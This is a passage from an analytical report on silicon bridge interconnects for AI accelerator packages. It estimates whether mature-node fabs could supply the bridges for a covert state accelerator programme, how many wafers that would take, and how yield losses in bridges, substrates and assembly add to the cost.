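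Equipment makers sell tools for each of these steps, and makers of motion and image sensors use similar ones, so many mature fabs have some relevant experience. But a plant that makes only display drivers or microcontrollers may have no deep etcher and no plating bath suited to such narrow holes, and it would need time to get both working reliably.

Capacitors are another obstacle for mature fabs. Mature radio and analogue processes often include flat metal-insulator-metal capacitors, but these store far less charge than the ones in new bridges. According to Hu and colleagues, the trench capacitors in TSMC's LSI dies have more than 50 times the density of an earlier flat capacitor for interposers. EMIB-T's flat capacitors have a little under half the density of TSMC's, but still at least 20 times that of the earlier flat capacitor. Ahmad and colleagues call EMIB-T's capacitors roughly comparable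 to those in 18A, Intel's leading-edge logic process. To match them, a fab with ordinary flat capacitors would have to learn to deposit much thinner and better insulating films.

A package can work with weaker capacitors, but its voltage will be less steady. In earlier TSMC work that Hu and colleagues cite, trench capacitors made the first voltage dip after a sudden demand for current 72 percent smaller. A secret programme without trench capacitors could run its memory more slowly, or buy separate silicon capacitors and place them elsewhere in the package.

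Intel showed ten metal layers for EMIB-T, up from four in EMIB, but 65-nanometre processes commonly have nine or ten. A 180-nanometre process usually has about six, and its operator could add more by repeating the same steps. Each extra layer takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect, and thick layers put more stress on the wafer. These problems would reduce the fab's output, but it could still build the bridge.

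### Mature fabs already in the business

The strongest evidence that mature fabs can make bridges comes from UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that gave up competing at the leading edge. In April 2026 its investor-relations manager said UMC was in production with a "bridge die solution", according to MarketBeat (2026). Chief executive Jason Wang confirmed this a quarter later in UMC's *Q2 2026 United Microelectronics Corp Earnings Call* (2026), adding that UMC would not offer a complete package like CoWoS. Neither named a customer.

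The customer is reportedly Intel. TrendForce's *PSMC Reportedly Becomes Intel’s Exclusive EMIB Silicon Capacitor Supplier* (2026) cites a report in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* that UMC makes EMIB bridges with a mature process in its 300-millimetre fabs in Taiwan and Singapore. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than UMC's own statement that it makes bridges for a customer. The report is still plausible, because UMC and Intel are already developing a 12-nanometre process together.

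The report does not specify which process UMC uses for the bridges or whether they have TSVs. UMC built its newest Singapore fab for 22- and 28-nanometre processes, but nothing in EMIB's published dimensions requires wiring that fine. If the bridges are plain, UMC's work proves only that a mature fab can make the easiest grade of bridge.

UMC has also done harder work. Wang said that it had discrete deep-trench capacitors in production and that its packaging business began with interposers. TrendForce's *UMC Reportedly Lands Qualcomm Deal for Advanced Packaging, Mass Production in 1Q26* (2025) reports that an interposer UMC developed for Qualcomm had passed electrical tests and entered trial production by July 2025. The interposer's capacitors reportedly reach 1,500 nanofarads per square millimetre, more than the TSMC capacitors that Hu and colleagues measured. Its sources are again unnamed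 people in the supply chain. UMC's public statements support the claim that it can make dense capacitors, but not the capacitance figure or Qualcomm's involvement.

If the reports are right, a company without a leading-edge process can make every part of a passive bridge that has TSVs. But UMC is not a typical mature fab. According to the same TrendForce article, it gained early experience with TSVs about a decade ago, on graphics processors for AMD. Wang told investors he thought UMC was ahead of its peers in advanced packaging. A fab without that history probably could not match it right away.

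Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), another Taiwanese maker of mature-node chips, supplies all the silicon capacitors for EMIB-T, according to the *Economic Daily News*. PSMC itself has announced a large expansion. It plans to have monthly capacity for 5,000 capacitor wafers of 200 millimetres and 8,000 to 10,000 of 300 millimetres in the second half of 2027. Production lines for 200-millimetre wafers are generally older than those for 300-millimetre wafers.

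DIGITIMES's *News tagged interposer* reports that PSMC also opened its Tongluo plant in November 2024 with equipment for making interposers, which are larger pieces of packaging silicon. PSMC's capacitors are separate components, so a bridge maker can leave some of the most demanding steps to another company.

Vanguard, a Taiwanese chipmaker affiliated with TSMC, shows how much help a fab may need to start this work. In 2024 Vanguard and the Dutch company NXP announced a joint 300-millimetre fab in Singapore. NXP (2024) said the fab would use technology licensed from TSMC to run 130 to 40 nanometre processes, for products such as power-management chips. Vanguard has since added silicon interposers to the plan, and said in May 2026 that TSMC was supporting the new line (DIGITIMES, *VIS joins CoWoS chain with TSMC-backed Singapore interposer foundry*).

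TSMC is giving the fab substantial help. TrendForce's *TSMC Affiliate VIS Reportedly Weighs Second 12-Inch Fab Amid Tight Capacity* (2026) reports that, according to Vanguard's president in May, more than 200 tools had already moved into the fab with TSMC's support. Trial production was under way, with mass production due in 2027. TSMC also provides the interposer technology under licence. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, gives the process as 30 to 40 nanometres, which does not match NXP's range, though the process is mature on either account.

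Adding interposers also reduced Vanguard's planned output. TrendForce reports that the Singapore fab's planned capacity fell 20 percent, from 55,000 to 44,000 wafers a month, when the company changed its product mix. Interposer wafers probably take more machine time than the simpler products they displaced. The comparison with bridges is imperfect because bridges are smaller and tolerate defects better. But both can need TSVs and thick copper, so Vanguard's case suggests that a mature fab can take on the harder passive grade within a few years if an experienced company provides the technology and tools.

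Without such a partner the work would probably take longer, but money and floor space may be as limiting as knowledge. UMC's fabs were 92 percent full in the third quarter of 2026. *開成法會了？* (黃, 2026) reports that UMC's board then approved about $3.2 billion of extra investment in Singapore and the Taiwanese city of Tainan, partly for silicon capacitors. Most of the money may be for other products, such as optical chips, and the new machines won't start arriving until late 2028. UMC also needs to keep its existing customers, whereas a government that cared more about secrecy than profit could take over an existing line and stop making its current products.

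### Do HBM4 and HBM4E need better bridges?

HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3, but a rough count suggests that it doesn't need much finer wiring. A plain EMIB bridge has two signal layers with 250 wires per millimetre each. According to SemiWiki, designers typically ground one wire in every four as a shield, which leaves 375 signals per millimetre. At that density, HBM4's 2,048 data lines take up about 5.5 millimetres of the die's edge, and an HBM stack is roughly 11 millimetres wide. Even if every second wire were a ground, the data lines would need only about 8.2 millimetres.

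The count leaves out control signals and doesn't account for interference between neighbouring wires, which grows with speed. Faster memory therefore tends to need more layers. Ahmad and colleagues describe work in which Samsung estimated that HBM4E could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E and five times as many as HBM2. Samsung proposed a silicon interposer with eight layers, a fifth fewer than its estimate, which implies that the estimate was ten.

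Intel's EMIB-T bridge for HBM4E also has ten metal layers, but only four of them carry signals, while Samsung uses six of its eight for signals. The two companies seem to agree roughly on how many layers a bridge needs, but not on how to use them. A 65-nanometre process can provide enough layers for either design.

Power is probably a bigger obstacle than wiring. Samsung expects HBM4E to consume 86 percent more power than HBM3E, and the memory interface on the processor needs extra supply connections that take space from signals. With a plain bridge, this current has to go around the bridge. With the TSVs and capacitors of EMIB-T and a modest change to the contacts, Intel's simulated link stayed readable at up to 16 gigabits per second per line. Signalling at that speed would be much harder on a plain bridge, even if all the wires fitted.

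Marvell, an American chip designer, loosens the wiring requirements by using a more advanced chip elsewhere in the package. It replaces the standard base die of the HBM stack with a custom one, which uses half as many data lines as a 16-gigabit HBM4E link and runs each at twice the speed. The longest connection shrinks from 6.5 to 1.5 millimetres. The design carries about 4.1 terabytes per second from each stack over wires 2 micrometres wide, on an organic interposer with nine routing layers. EMIB's wires were already that narrow. But the custom base die needs an advanced logic process, so a state without access to one would gain little from the design.

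Future bridges will also have finer contacts, but an old lithography machine can easily print them. Ahmad and colleagues expect that below 25 micrometres the difficulty will be making tiny solder bumps and placing the dies accurately, so most of the extra work would be in packaging. Testing would also become harder for the bridge maker.

Almost any mature fab can make passive bridges without TSVs, as long as it has copper wiring and someone to thin its wafers. Fewer can make passive bridges with TSVs and dense capacitors, because the fab needs special tools, or the money and time to install them. Some mature fabs may be able to make active bridges, but there is little public evidence about which processes these bridges need.

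A secret programme would not have to match the newest commercial package. Intel sold a version of its Sapphire Rapids processor with HBM on plain EMIB bridges, so the easiest grade is good enough for an older generation of memory. An accelerator built that way would have less memory bandwidth than a current one, so the programme would need more of them to do the same work. A state that wanted HBM4E at full speed would need one of the better-equipped fabs.

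## How many wafers of bridges does an accelerator programme need?

A programme that built a million accelerators a year, each with twelve long bridges, would need roughly 800 to 950 wafers of bridge dies a month. With full silicon interposers instead, it would need 4,000 to 6,000. Smaller bridges would cut the number of bridge wafers by half or more, and larger packages would raise it, but it would still be small compared with the output of a single large mature fab.

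### A worked example

The test package that Hu and colleagues built has an interposer layer of 43 by 58 millimetres. Suppose a fab could either make this layer as one sheet of silicon or replace it with twelve bridges of 3 by 18 millimetres, the size of the long Intel test bridge that Ahmad and colleagues describe. These sizes are illustrative, since they come from two companies' test packages and no known product combines them. The example also ignores yield by assuming that every piece works and survives assembly.

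A standard formula estimates how many pieces fit on a wafer:

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one piece. The first term is the wafer's area divided by S. The second term subtracts the incomplete pieces at the round edge, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square with area S. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, uses the same formula to estimate manufacturing costs.

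For a 300-millimetre wafer, the two cases are:

interposer (S = 2,494 square millimetres): 28.3 − 13.3 = about 15 per wafer

bridge (S = 54 square millimetres): 1,309 − 91 = about 1,200 per wafer

At twelve bridges a package, one wafer of bridges serves about 100 packages, while one wafer of interposers serves 15.

| Packages per year | Interposer wafers per month | Bridge wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
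| 1,000,000 | About 5,600 | About 820 |
| 100,000 | About 560 | About 82 |

Fabs move 300-millimetre wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25 each. A month's supply of bridges for the smaller programme would fit in four carriers.

Most of the saving comes from using less silicon. Twelve bridges have a combined area of 648 square millimetres, about a quarter of the interposer's. The rest of the saving comes from the bridges' size, because small dies waste less silicon at the edge of a round wafer.

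### Checking the formula against a layout

The formula's edge correction is crude and becomes unreliable when the pieces are large. Drawing the pieces on the wafer is a better check. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025) explain in *CATCH* that a dicing blade normally cuts right across the wafer, so the pieces must lie on a regular grid. They also need gaps for the blade and a margin at the wafer's rim. *Muchisim* (2023), a simulator for processors made of many chips, allows 0.2 millimetres for each gap and 4 millimetres for the rim.

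With those allowances, a grid still has room for 20 of the interposers, in two middle rows of six and two outer rows of four, whereas the formula gives only 15. The grid holds about 1,050 bridges, 14 percent fewer than the formula gives. A gap of 0.2 millimetres adds 7 percent to the width of a 3-millimetre bridge but very little to that of a 43-millimetre interposer.

On these counts, a million packages a year would take about 4,200 interposer wafers or 950 bridge wafers a month. Bridges would need between a fifth and a quarter as many wafers as interposers, compared with about a seventh according to the formula. A real fab would lose some more area to test structures. It could recover a little by separating the bridges with plasma instead of a blade, because plasma can follow staggered rows.

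Some older fabs run 200-millimetre wafers. The formula gives about 520 bridges per wafer at that size, so the larger programme would need about 1,900 of these wafers a month.

### Bridge counts and sizes in real packages

Twelve bridges is a realistic number for a recent accelerator. *Intel Details Ponte Vecchio Accelerator*, AleksandarK's report on a 2022 Intel conference talk, lists 11 bridges for Ponte Vecchio, which has eight HBM stacks. Nvidia's B200 has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, according to TechInsights, so it needs at least nine bridges if each stack has its own.

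Intel now says that a package 80 millimetres square uses 12 bridges and one 120 millimetres square uses 20, according to Kwon (2026). Kwon's article, *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, reports on a company briefing in December 2026. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) cites another Korean outlet's account of the same briefing and gives more than 20 bridges for the larger package. Intel has begun making the first batches of the larger package.

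The number of bridges will probably keep rising. Gardner writes in *Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry* that Intel expects to use 30 or more bridges by 2028, in packages with at least sixteen HBM stacks. Kwon reports a long-term plan for a package 240 millimetres square with over 200 bridges.

The total area of the bridges in a package is a better guide to wafer demand than their number, because designers can use a few large bridges in place of many small ones. AnandTech's *The March of More Silicon* describes Intel's Sapphire Rapids, which has four main dies. Its successor, Emerald Rapids, has two. 3D InCites found that this change cut the number of bridges from ten to three, with the middle one made wider to carry more connections.

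Published bridge sizes are harder to find than counts, but Apple's M1 Ultra, a desktop processor, gives some indirect evidence. James reports that a teardown confirmed a silicon bridge between its two dies. TechInsights' *Apple Joins 3D-Fabric Portfolio with M1 Ultra?* puts the die edge facing the bridge at more than 18 millimetres. This is the length of the die edge, not the bridge, but a bridge that served the whole edge would be about as long as Intel's test bridge. So 18 millimetres seems reasonable for a link between two large logic dies.

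The bridge in the worked example is probably too long for a link to memory, because an HBM stack is only about 11 millimetres wide. The bridges in ASE's test module, which measure 3 by 12 and 3 by 10 millimetres, may be a better model for those links. Most of Intel's older bridges were smaller still, under 5 by 5 millimetres. Since most of the bridges in an accelerator connect memory, the worked example probably overstates how much silicon the bridges need.

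### Smaller bridges and larger packages

The table applies the formula to a million packages a year, with three sizes of bridge and three counts per package.

| Bridge size | Bridges per wafer | Wafers per month at 12 a package | At 20 | At 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 mm | About 2,700 | 370 | 620 | 930 |
| 3 by 12 mm | About 1,850 | 540 | 900 | 1,350 |
| 3 by 18 mm | About 1,200 | 820 | 1,370 | 2,050 |

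A real package would probably mix bridge sizes. If each package used two 3 by 18 millimetre bridges for the logic dies and ten 3 by 12 millimetre bridges for the memory, the programme would need about 590 wafers a month. Making each design on its own wafers would add only a few partly used wafers to that total.

The highest number in the table, 2,050, is for a much more powerful accelerator than the one in the worked example. Intel's package for 2028 is supposed to hold more than 12 reticles of dies, or about 10,000 square millimetres. Only four square interposers of that area fit on a wafer, so making a million a year would take about 21,000 wafers a month. As packages get larger, the number of interposer wafers rises faster than the number of bridges.

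A government that wanted a fixed amount of computing power could also build fewer, larger packages. Intel's 120-millimetre package has 2.25 times the area of the 80-millimetre one but only about 1.7 times as many bridges. If computing power grows in proportion to area, the larger package needs about a quarter fewer bridges for the same computing power.

Bridges may also grow, as Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel's roadmap includes larger and longer ones. Doubling the area of every bridge would roughly double the number of wafers, so a package with 30 bridges of 6 by 18 millimetres would raise the total to around 4,200 wafers a month, about a fifth of what the equivalent interposers would need.

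### Intel's wafer-utilisation figures

Wafer utilisation is the share of a wafer's area that ends up in complete pieces. Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, puts it at about 90 percent for EMIB-T bridges, but says it can fall as low as 60 percent for full-size interposers in packages above eight reticles.

Intel has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells EMIB-T as an alternative to interposers, but simple geometry roughly supports both. The formula's 1,218 bridges of 3 by 18 millimetres would cover 93 percent of a wafer. The grid with gaps and a rim gives 80 percent, so Intel's figure probably doesn't count all the area a fab loses to cutting and the wafer's edge. Eight reticles is about 6,800 square millimetres. A wafer has room for six interposers of that area if they are rectangles of roughly 100 by 68 millimetres, and those six would cover 58 percent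 of the wafer.

(The dies-per-wafer formula is useless at this size. It gives about two interposers per wafer, when a drawing shows that six fit.)

The contrast is weaker for the packages in the worked example. Twenty interposers of 43 by 58 millimetres cover 71 percent of a wafer, compared with 80 percent for the bridges under the same assumptions, so better utilisation would save only about an eighth of the wafers. The other savings come from leaving out the silicon between the bridges and do not depend on wafers being round.

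Gardner also counts the substrate. Intel's suppliers embed the bridges in large rectangular panels and then cut the panels into rectangular substrates, so little of each panel is wasted at the edges.

### Why CoWoS-L still fills as many wafers

The moulded interposer in CoWoS-L is as large as the silicon one it replaces, so each package in the worked example would still take up 2,494 square millimetres of carrier wafer. A million such packages a year would occupy between 4,200 and 5,600 carrier wafers a month, the same as with silicon interposers. The fab would also have to make 820 to 950 wafers of LSI dies a month. The total number of wafers would rise by about 15 to 23 percent, even though the silicon in the finished interposer shrinks by about three-quarters.

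Gardner criticises Intel's competitors on the same point, but accepts that they can make the LSI dies efficiently. The carrier wafers, however, need only coarse wiring and no TSVs. The 82 or 820 wafers a month therefore cover all the interconnect silicon needed for either EMIB-T or CoWoS-L, but CoWoS-L also needs carrier wafers to connect the dies.

### How much of a mature fab is that?

Vanguard and NXP's Singapore fab, with its planned 44,000 wafers a month, gives a sense of scale.

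| Programme | Bridge wafers per month | Share of a 44,000-wafer fab |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 packages a year, 12 long bridges each | 82 | 0.2 percent |
| 1,000,000 packages a year, 12 long bridges each | 820 | 1.9 percent |
| 1,000,000 packages a year, 30 long bridges each | 2,050 | 4.7 percent |

The 820 wafers come to about 27 a day. PSMC plans roughly ten times that capacity for 300-millimetre wafers of silicon capacitors, another passive part for AI packages.

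These shares assume that every wafer takes the same machine time. A wafer of bridges with TSVs, dense capacitors and ten metal layers probably takes more than a wafer of typical mature chips, as Vanguard's interposers seem to. Even if it took twice the average, the million-package programme would use less than 4 percent of the fab's capacity. A few machines, such as deep etchers, could still reach capacity long before the fab as a whole does.

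World capacity is so much larger that a rough estimate is enough. Fabs running processes of 28 nanometres and above can make perhaps several million wafers a month, with smaller wafers converted to 300-millimetre ones by area. If the total is five million, the 820 bridge wafers would be less than 0.02 percent of it. Many of those fabs lack copper wiring or the tools for TSVs, but even if only a tenth of the capacity were suitable, the share would be under 0.2 percent.

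A fab might not even have to turn customers away to make the bridges. At UMC's recent utilisation of 92 percent, a fab with capacity for 44,000 wafers a month would have room for about 3,500 more. That would be enough for any of the programmes in these tables, as long as the right machines were idle.

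## What do bridges add to yield loss and assembly work?

A million accelerators a year would need only about 820 wafers of bridges a month if every bridge worked and every package survived assembly. In practice some of both fail, and the usable share is called the yield. Bridges raise the yield of the silicon wiring because a stray defect ruins a small bridge instead of a whole interposer. But they also add delicate assembly steps, where a mistake can ruin logic dies and HBM that cost far more than the bridge. TSMC says it now loses less than 2 percent of its packages at 5.5 reticles. A manufacturer without that experience could lose half or more of its packages at first.

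### What small dies save

A speck of dust or a flaw in the copper can break a wire anywhere on a wafer. If such defects fall at random and one is enough to ruin a piece, the share of good pieces is:

Y = exp(−AD)

Here A is the area of the piece and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit area. Their product is the average number of fatal defects on one piece, and the formula gives the probability that a piece has none.

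Suppose D is 0.02 per square centimetre. This is an assumed value, chosen for illustration. For the interposer of 43 by 58 millimetres and the bridge of 3 by 18 millimetres, the results are:

interposer (24.94 square centimetres): AD = 0.50, so Y = about 61 percent

bridge (0.54 square centimetres): AD = 0.011, so Y = about 99 percent

The fab would have to make 65 percent more interposers than it needed, but only 1 percent more bridges. It would discard the bad bridges before packaging.

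The next table repeats the calculation for a cleaner and a dirtier fab. The last column gives the chance that twelve untested bridges picked at random all work.

| Defects per square centimetre | Good interposers | Good bridges | Twelve untested bridges all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 61% | 99% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 95% | 52% |

TSMC's interposers probably do much better than 61 percent. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95 to 99 percent. If every bad interposer ruined a package, a yield of 95 percent would require at most about 0.002 defects per square centimetre. The defect rate could be higher if TSMC tests its interposers before mounting chips and leaves the bad ones empty. Still, TSMC engineers Hou, Lee and colleagues write in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* that small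 LSI dies have a better intrinsic yield than a large silicon interposer.

Bridges have the greatest yield advantage over large interposers at a fab with a high defect rate. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a fab could hardly make large interposers, but 95 percent of its bridges would work. A state with mediocre mature fabs would therefore gain more from bridges than TSMC does.

A fab making bridges would also have to find the bad ones. Many mature fabs lack the equipment to probe a bridge's dense contacts. If a fab skipped this test, 12 percent of packages would contain at least one bad bridge at a defect density of 0.02 per square centimetre, and nearly half would at 0.1.

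### What each placement costs

An interposer arrives as one piece, but a factory has to place and connect every bridge separately. If each bridge succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent of one another, the share of packages in which all n bridges work is:

package yield = pⁿ

| Bridges in the package | 95% success per bridge | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 89% | 99% |
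| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 38 | 14% | 68% | 96% |
| 200 | Almost none | 13% | 82% |

Intel currently uses 12 bridges in packages 80 millimetres square and 20 in packages 120 millimetres square, and its plans include packages with 38 and 200 bridges. If each bridge had a 99 percent chance of success, 18 of every 100 packages with 20 bridges would be lost. Packages with 200 bridges would reach a 98 percent yield only if no more than about one bridge in 10,000 failed.

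Each solder joint must be even more reliable. A bridge has about 8,000 joints, so if bad joints were the only problem, a 99 percent success rate per bridge would allow one bad joint in about 800,000, and 99.9 percent would allow one in 8 million.

The formula somewhat overestimates yield loss because failures tend to cluster. A badly bent board may spoil five bridges at once, so the same number of failed bridges ruins fewer packages. Memory links also usually have a few spare lanes that can replace broken ones, so a single bad joint does not always ruin a package.

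Placing the bridges takes little machine time, but it is hard to place every one to within a few micrometres. A package with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks on a silicon interposer needs 11 placements, one for each of the ten dies and one to mount the finished module on its substrate. An EMIB package with the same dies and twelve bridges needs 22, ten for the dies and twelve for the bridges, because it has no separate module to mount. Even if each bridge took a full minute to place, the 1.2 million bridges in 100,000 packages would take 20,000 machine-hours, which three machines running day and night could finish in a year.

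### How placements fail

Chip Scale Review (2022) reproduces a list of bonding problems from an Intel conference paper. The list includes die shift, die warpage, the choice of adhesive film and the alignment of vias with the pads on the die.

Die shift means that the bridge ends up slightly away from its intended position. The placement machine may misplace it, or it may move while the adhesive sets or the resin flows around it. Rotation is a bigger problem for long bridges because their ends move farther. If an 18-millimetre bridge turns by a tenth of a degree, each end moves sideways by about 16 micrometres. At a contact pitch of 25 micrometres, vias at the ends would miss their pads. The ends of a 5-millimetre bridge would move by only about 4 micrometres. Replacing several short bridges with one long one therefore reduces the number of parts to place but requires more accurate placement.

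In *Evaluation of adaptive processes for the embedding of bare dies*, Kahle, Ostmann and Schein (2019) studied a similar process, which embeds thin dies in cavities in 600 by 600 millimetre panels. They considered potentially low yield its biggest disadvantage and attributed it to inaccurate placement and the tolerances of the embedding steps. To compensate, they measured where each die had landed and adjusted the later steps to match. A bridge maker could do the same only to a limited extent, because each via must also line up with a bump on the die above, and those bumps are in a fixed pattern.

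Errors in the cavity's depth cause a different kind of failure. If the floor slopes, the bridge tilts and the resin above it is thicker at one end. A laser set for the thin end may stop before it reaches the pads at the thick end, leaving those connections open, while one set for the thick end may damage pads at the thin end. In EMIB-T, a tilted bridge may also fail to touch some of the pads beneath it. TSMC avoids cavities, but its LSI dies can still shift in the moulding compound.

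The mixed bump sizes on the upper dies also cause failures. In Intel's test package, with pitches from 110 down to 36 micrometres, the largest bumps contain nearly 30 times as much solder as the smallest, if a bump's dimensions scale with its pitch. All the bumps have to touch their pads at the same time. Small bumps that are too short leave open connections, but pressing the die down harder can squeeze solder sideways until neighbouring bumps short-circuit.

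Finer pitches leave less solder to absorb such errors. Reducing the pitch from 36 to 25 micrometres removes about two-thirds of the solder in each bump. Ahmad and colleagues expect shorts and open connections to become much more likely below 25 micrometres. They report that Intel has validated a pitch of 35 to 36 micrometres on packages with two reticles of silicon and aimed to certify it for 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. Intel's new 120-millimetre package holds about nine reticles of silicon, so it presumably uses a coarser bump pitch.

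Heat makes all of these problems worse. In their study of ASE's bridge package, Wudjud and colleagues list an expansion of 2.8 parts per million per degree Celsius for silicon and 16.9 for the metal in the components. Organic substrates expand at a rate closer to the metal's. When the temperature rises by 220 degrees, roughly as it does during soldering, a 50-millimetre strip of silicon grows by about 31 micrometres, while a strip of the metal the same length grows by about 186. Because the materials are joined, they cannot expand separately, and the package bends, which engineers call warpage.

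Larger packages bow more. At the same curvature, bow height grows with the square of the package's width, so a 120-millimetre package bows 2.25 times as much as an 80-millimetre one, and a 240-millimetre package nine times as much. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warpage in the 240-millimetre sample that Intel exhibited in 2026.

Fewer large packages also fit on each panel, as GeekRadar points out. Intel describes the 240-millimetre package as a quarter of a panel. The same panel would fit about 16 packages of 120 millimetres or 36 of 80 millimetres, ignoring cutting gaps. Each failed large package therefore wastes more of the panel.

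Moulded interposers have to stay flat too. Hou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that mounting the module on its substrate would become the bottleneck at five to six reticles, when the interposer's longer side reaches 75 to 85 millimetres. They proposed extending the interposer's wiring layers across the whole substrate, so that larger solder balls, 400 to 500 micrometres apart, could connect the layers to the substrate. To test the structure, they built mechanical samples 91 millimetres square, each with 18 LSI dies, six logic dies and twelve HBM stacks. A stiffening ring kept warpage within 200 micrometres at room temperature and 120 micrometres at 240 degrees. The tests did not measure production yield. TSMC has since put 5.5-reticle packages into volume production, though not necessarily by this method.

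Bridges may not be the main cause of warpage. In Wudjud and colleagues' simulations, changing the embedded parts did not affect how much the moulded module bent. Stress inside the package rose, however, from about 21 megapascals with two bridges to 40 with five sets of power components, and was highest near the module's corners. The module was only about one reticle in area, so the result may not hold for a large accelerator. But it suggests that much of the warpage comes from the package's size and mixture of materials, which would also cause warpage in a package with a silicon interposer.

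### Yields reported in 2026

Manufacturers rarely publish yields, and the few public figures measure different things. The most specific comes from TSMC, which said at a 2026 industry summit that yields for its 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages consistently exceed 98 percent across several AI products and sometimes reach 99 percent, according to TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026). These packages are too large for TSMC's silicon interposers, so most presumably contain bridges. TSMC has an interest in reporting a high number, but if the figure is right, bridges can be used in volume production with very low yield loss.

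The usual yield figure for EMIB-T is 90 percent. It seems to come from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, whose estimate Mujtaba reports in *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* on the technology site Wccftech. In August, TrendForce cited Wccftech for an EMIB-T assembly yield approaching 90 percent. The headline of Hess (2026), in *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction*, also gives 90 percent. These reports may all rest on a single estimate.

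In May, another analyst cautioned in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* that the 90 percent yield came from technology validation, the trials a company runs before production. Kuo expected going from 90 to 98 percent to be harder than reaching 90. That is plausible, because Intel would have to eliminate four out of every five remaining failures. If bridges were the only cause of failure in a package with 20 of them, the success rate per bridge would have to rise from about 99.5 to 99.9 percent.

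Intel's benchmark is ordinary flip-chip packaging, in which dies sit directly on the substrate without bridges. Kuo puts the industry's yield for such packages above 98 percent. According to Mujtaba, Intel says EMIB's yields are comparable. This claim probably refers to the older versions, which Intel has made in large numbers. Kwon reports that Intel has shipped more than 150 million products with either EMIB-M or Foveros, its method of stacking dies.

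The weakest yield figure is for substrates. TrendForce, citing the news site MoneyDJ, reports that the Taiwanese substrate maker Unimicron was working towards an initial EMIB yield of around 50 percent. Since this was a target, the actual yield was probably lower. In the same article, TrendForce also identifies substrates as the main bottleneck for EMIB-T, citing Wccftech.

Intel sounded more confident in December. Kwon reports that Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's advanced packaging, told reporters that substrate yield was above the company's year-end target and that reliability was not an obstacle. But he gave no number for the yield or the target, so it is unclear how high the yield is. GeekRadar notes that Intel also did not disclose how many of its 120-millimetre packages work.

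MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer and EMIB customer, told investors that the EMIB process for its second data-centre chip had reached a very good yield, according to Liu (2026), in *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp*. MediaTek sees the results directly, but it has reasons to reassure its investors, and Liu reports no yield figure. Mass production of the chip is not due until 2028.

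### Wasted boards and wasted memory

A yield of 50 percent for substrates is much less serious than the same yield for assembly. When a substrate fails its test, the factory loses a board and the bridges inside it. When a package fails after assembly, the factory also loses the logic dies and HBM, because nobody can recover them from the finished package. The number of sets of dies a programme needs depends only on the later loss:

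sets of dies = good packages ÷ assembly yield

For 100,000 good packages, each with eight HBM stacks, this gives:

| Assembly yield | Sets of dies needed | Sets lost | HBM stacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 102,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 90% | 111,000 | 11,000 | 89,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 |

A programme with an assembly yield of 90 percent and a substrate yield of 50 percent would have to start 222,000 substrates to get 100,000 good packages, but would need only 111,000 sets of dies. It would use more than twice as many bridges as a perfect process. For a million packages a year with twelve long bridges each, the bridges would take about 1,840 wafers a month instead of about 820. That is only about 4 percent of the 44,000 wafers a month that Vanguard and NXP's Singapore fab is now due to make, down from 55,000.

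All of this assumes that the factory finds its bad substrates before it attaches dies to them. If half of the substrates are bad and the test misses one bad substrate in twenty, nearly 5 percent of those that pass will be faulty. Each of those would ruin a set of dies. A newcomer with low substrate yield therefore needs a very good test.

TSMC's chip-last order gives CoWoS-L a similar checkpoint, but the later steps remain risky because a module that fails while being mounted on its substrate already contains all of its logic and memory.

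Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that a B200 contains about $2,900 of HBM and $900 of logic dies, and that failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each good one, with a plausible range of $420 to $1,700. An extra $1,000 on $3,800 of dies corresponds to a packaging yield of about 79 percent.

That percentage rests on an assumption rather than a measurement, as Epoch AI explains in its methodology that it assumed a yield between 65 and 95 percent for CoWoS-L. By the same arithmetic, a 98 percent yield would add about $80 to the cost of each B200, and a 50 percent yield would add $3,800.

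Commercial buyers care about these differences. Google plans to use EMIB-T for an AI processor due in the second half of 2027, and Kuo argues that Google needs production yields near 98 percent because low cost is its advantage over Nvidia. A government might be willing to pay twice as much for an accelerator, but physical supply would be a problem because each failed package wastes HBM that it may have trouble replacing.

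The programme could reduce the waste by using partly faulty packages. Nvidia's H100 has room for six memory stacks but uses five, so an accelerator can work with one of its memory sites switched off. If a bridge to one stack is broken, the programme might therefore lose some memory bandwidth instead of a whole package. A broken bridge between two logic dies would be harder to work around.

### The Blackwell delay of 2024

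Nvidia's Blackwell was the first accelerator to use CoWoS-L in high volume. In August 2024, Nvidia acknowledged production challenges and said it had changed the "GPU mask to improve production yield" (Fortune, 2024). A mask is the patterned plate that a lithography machine uses to print one layer of a chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the time that the chip had needed no functional changes, according to Fierce Sensors. But in October he said that a design flaw had made the yield low and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault", as quoted in TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*. Nvidia's chief financial officer later confirmed that the new mask had improved yields, in a statement reproduced in TipRanks' *Nvidia CFO sees Blackwell demand to exceed supply for ‘several quarters’*.

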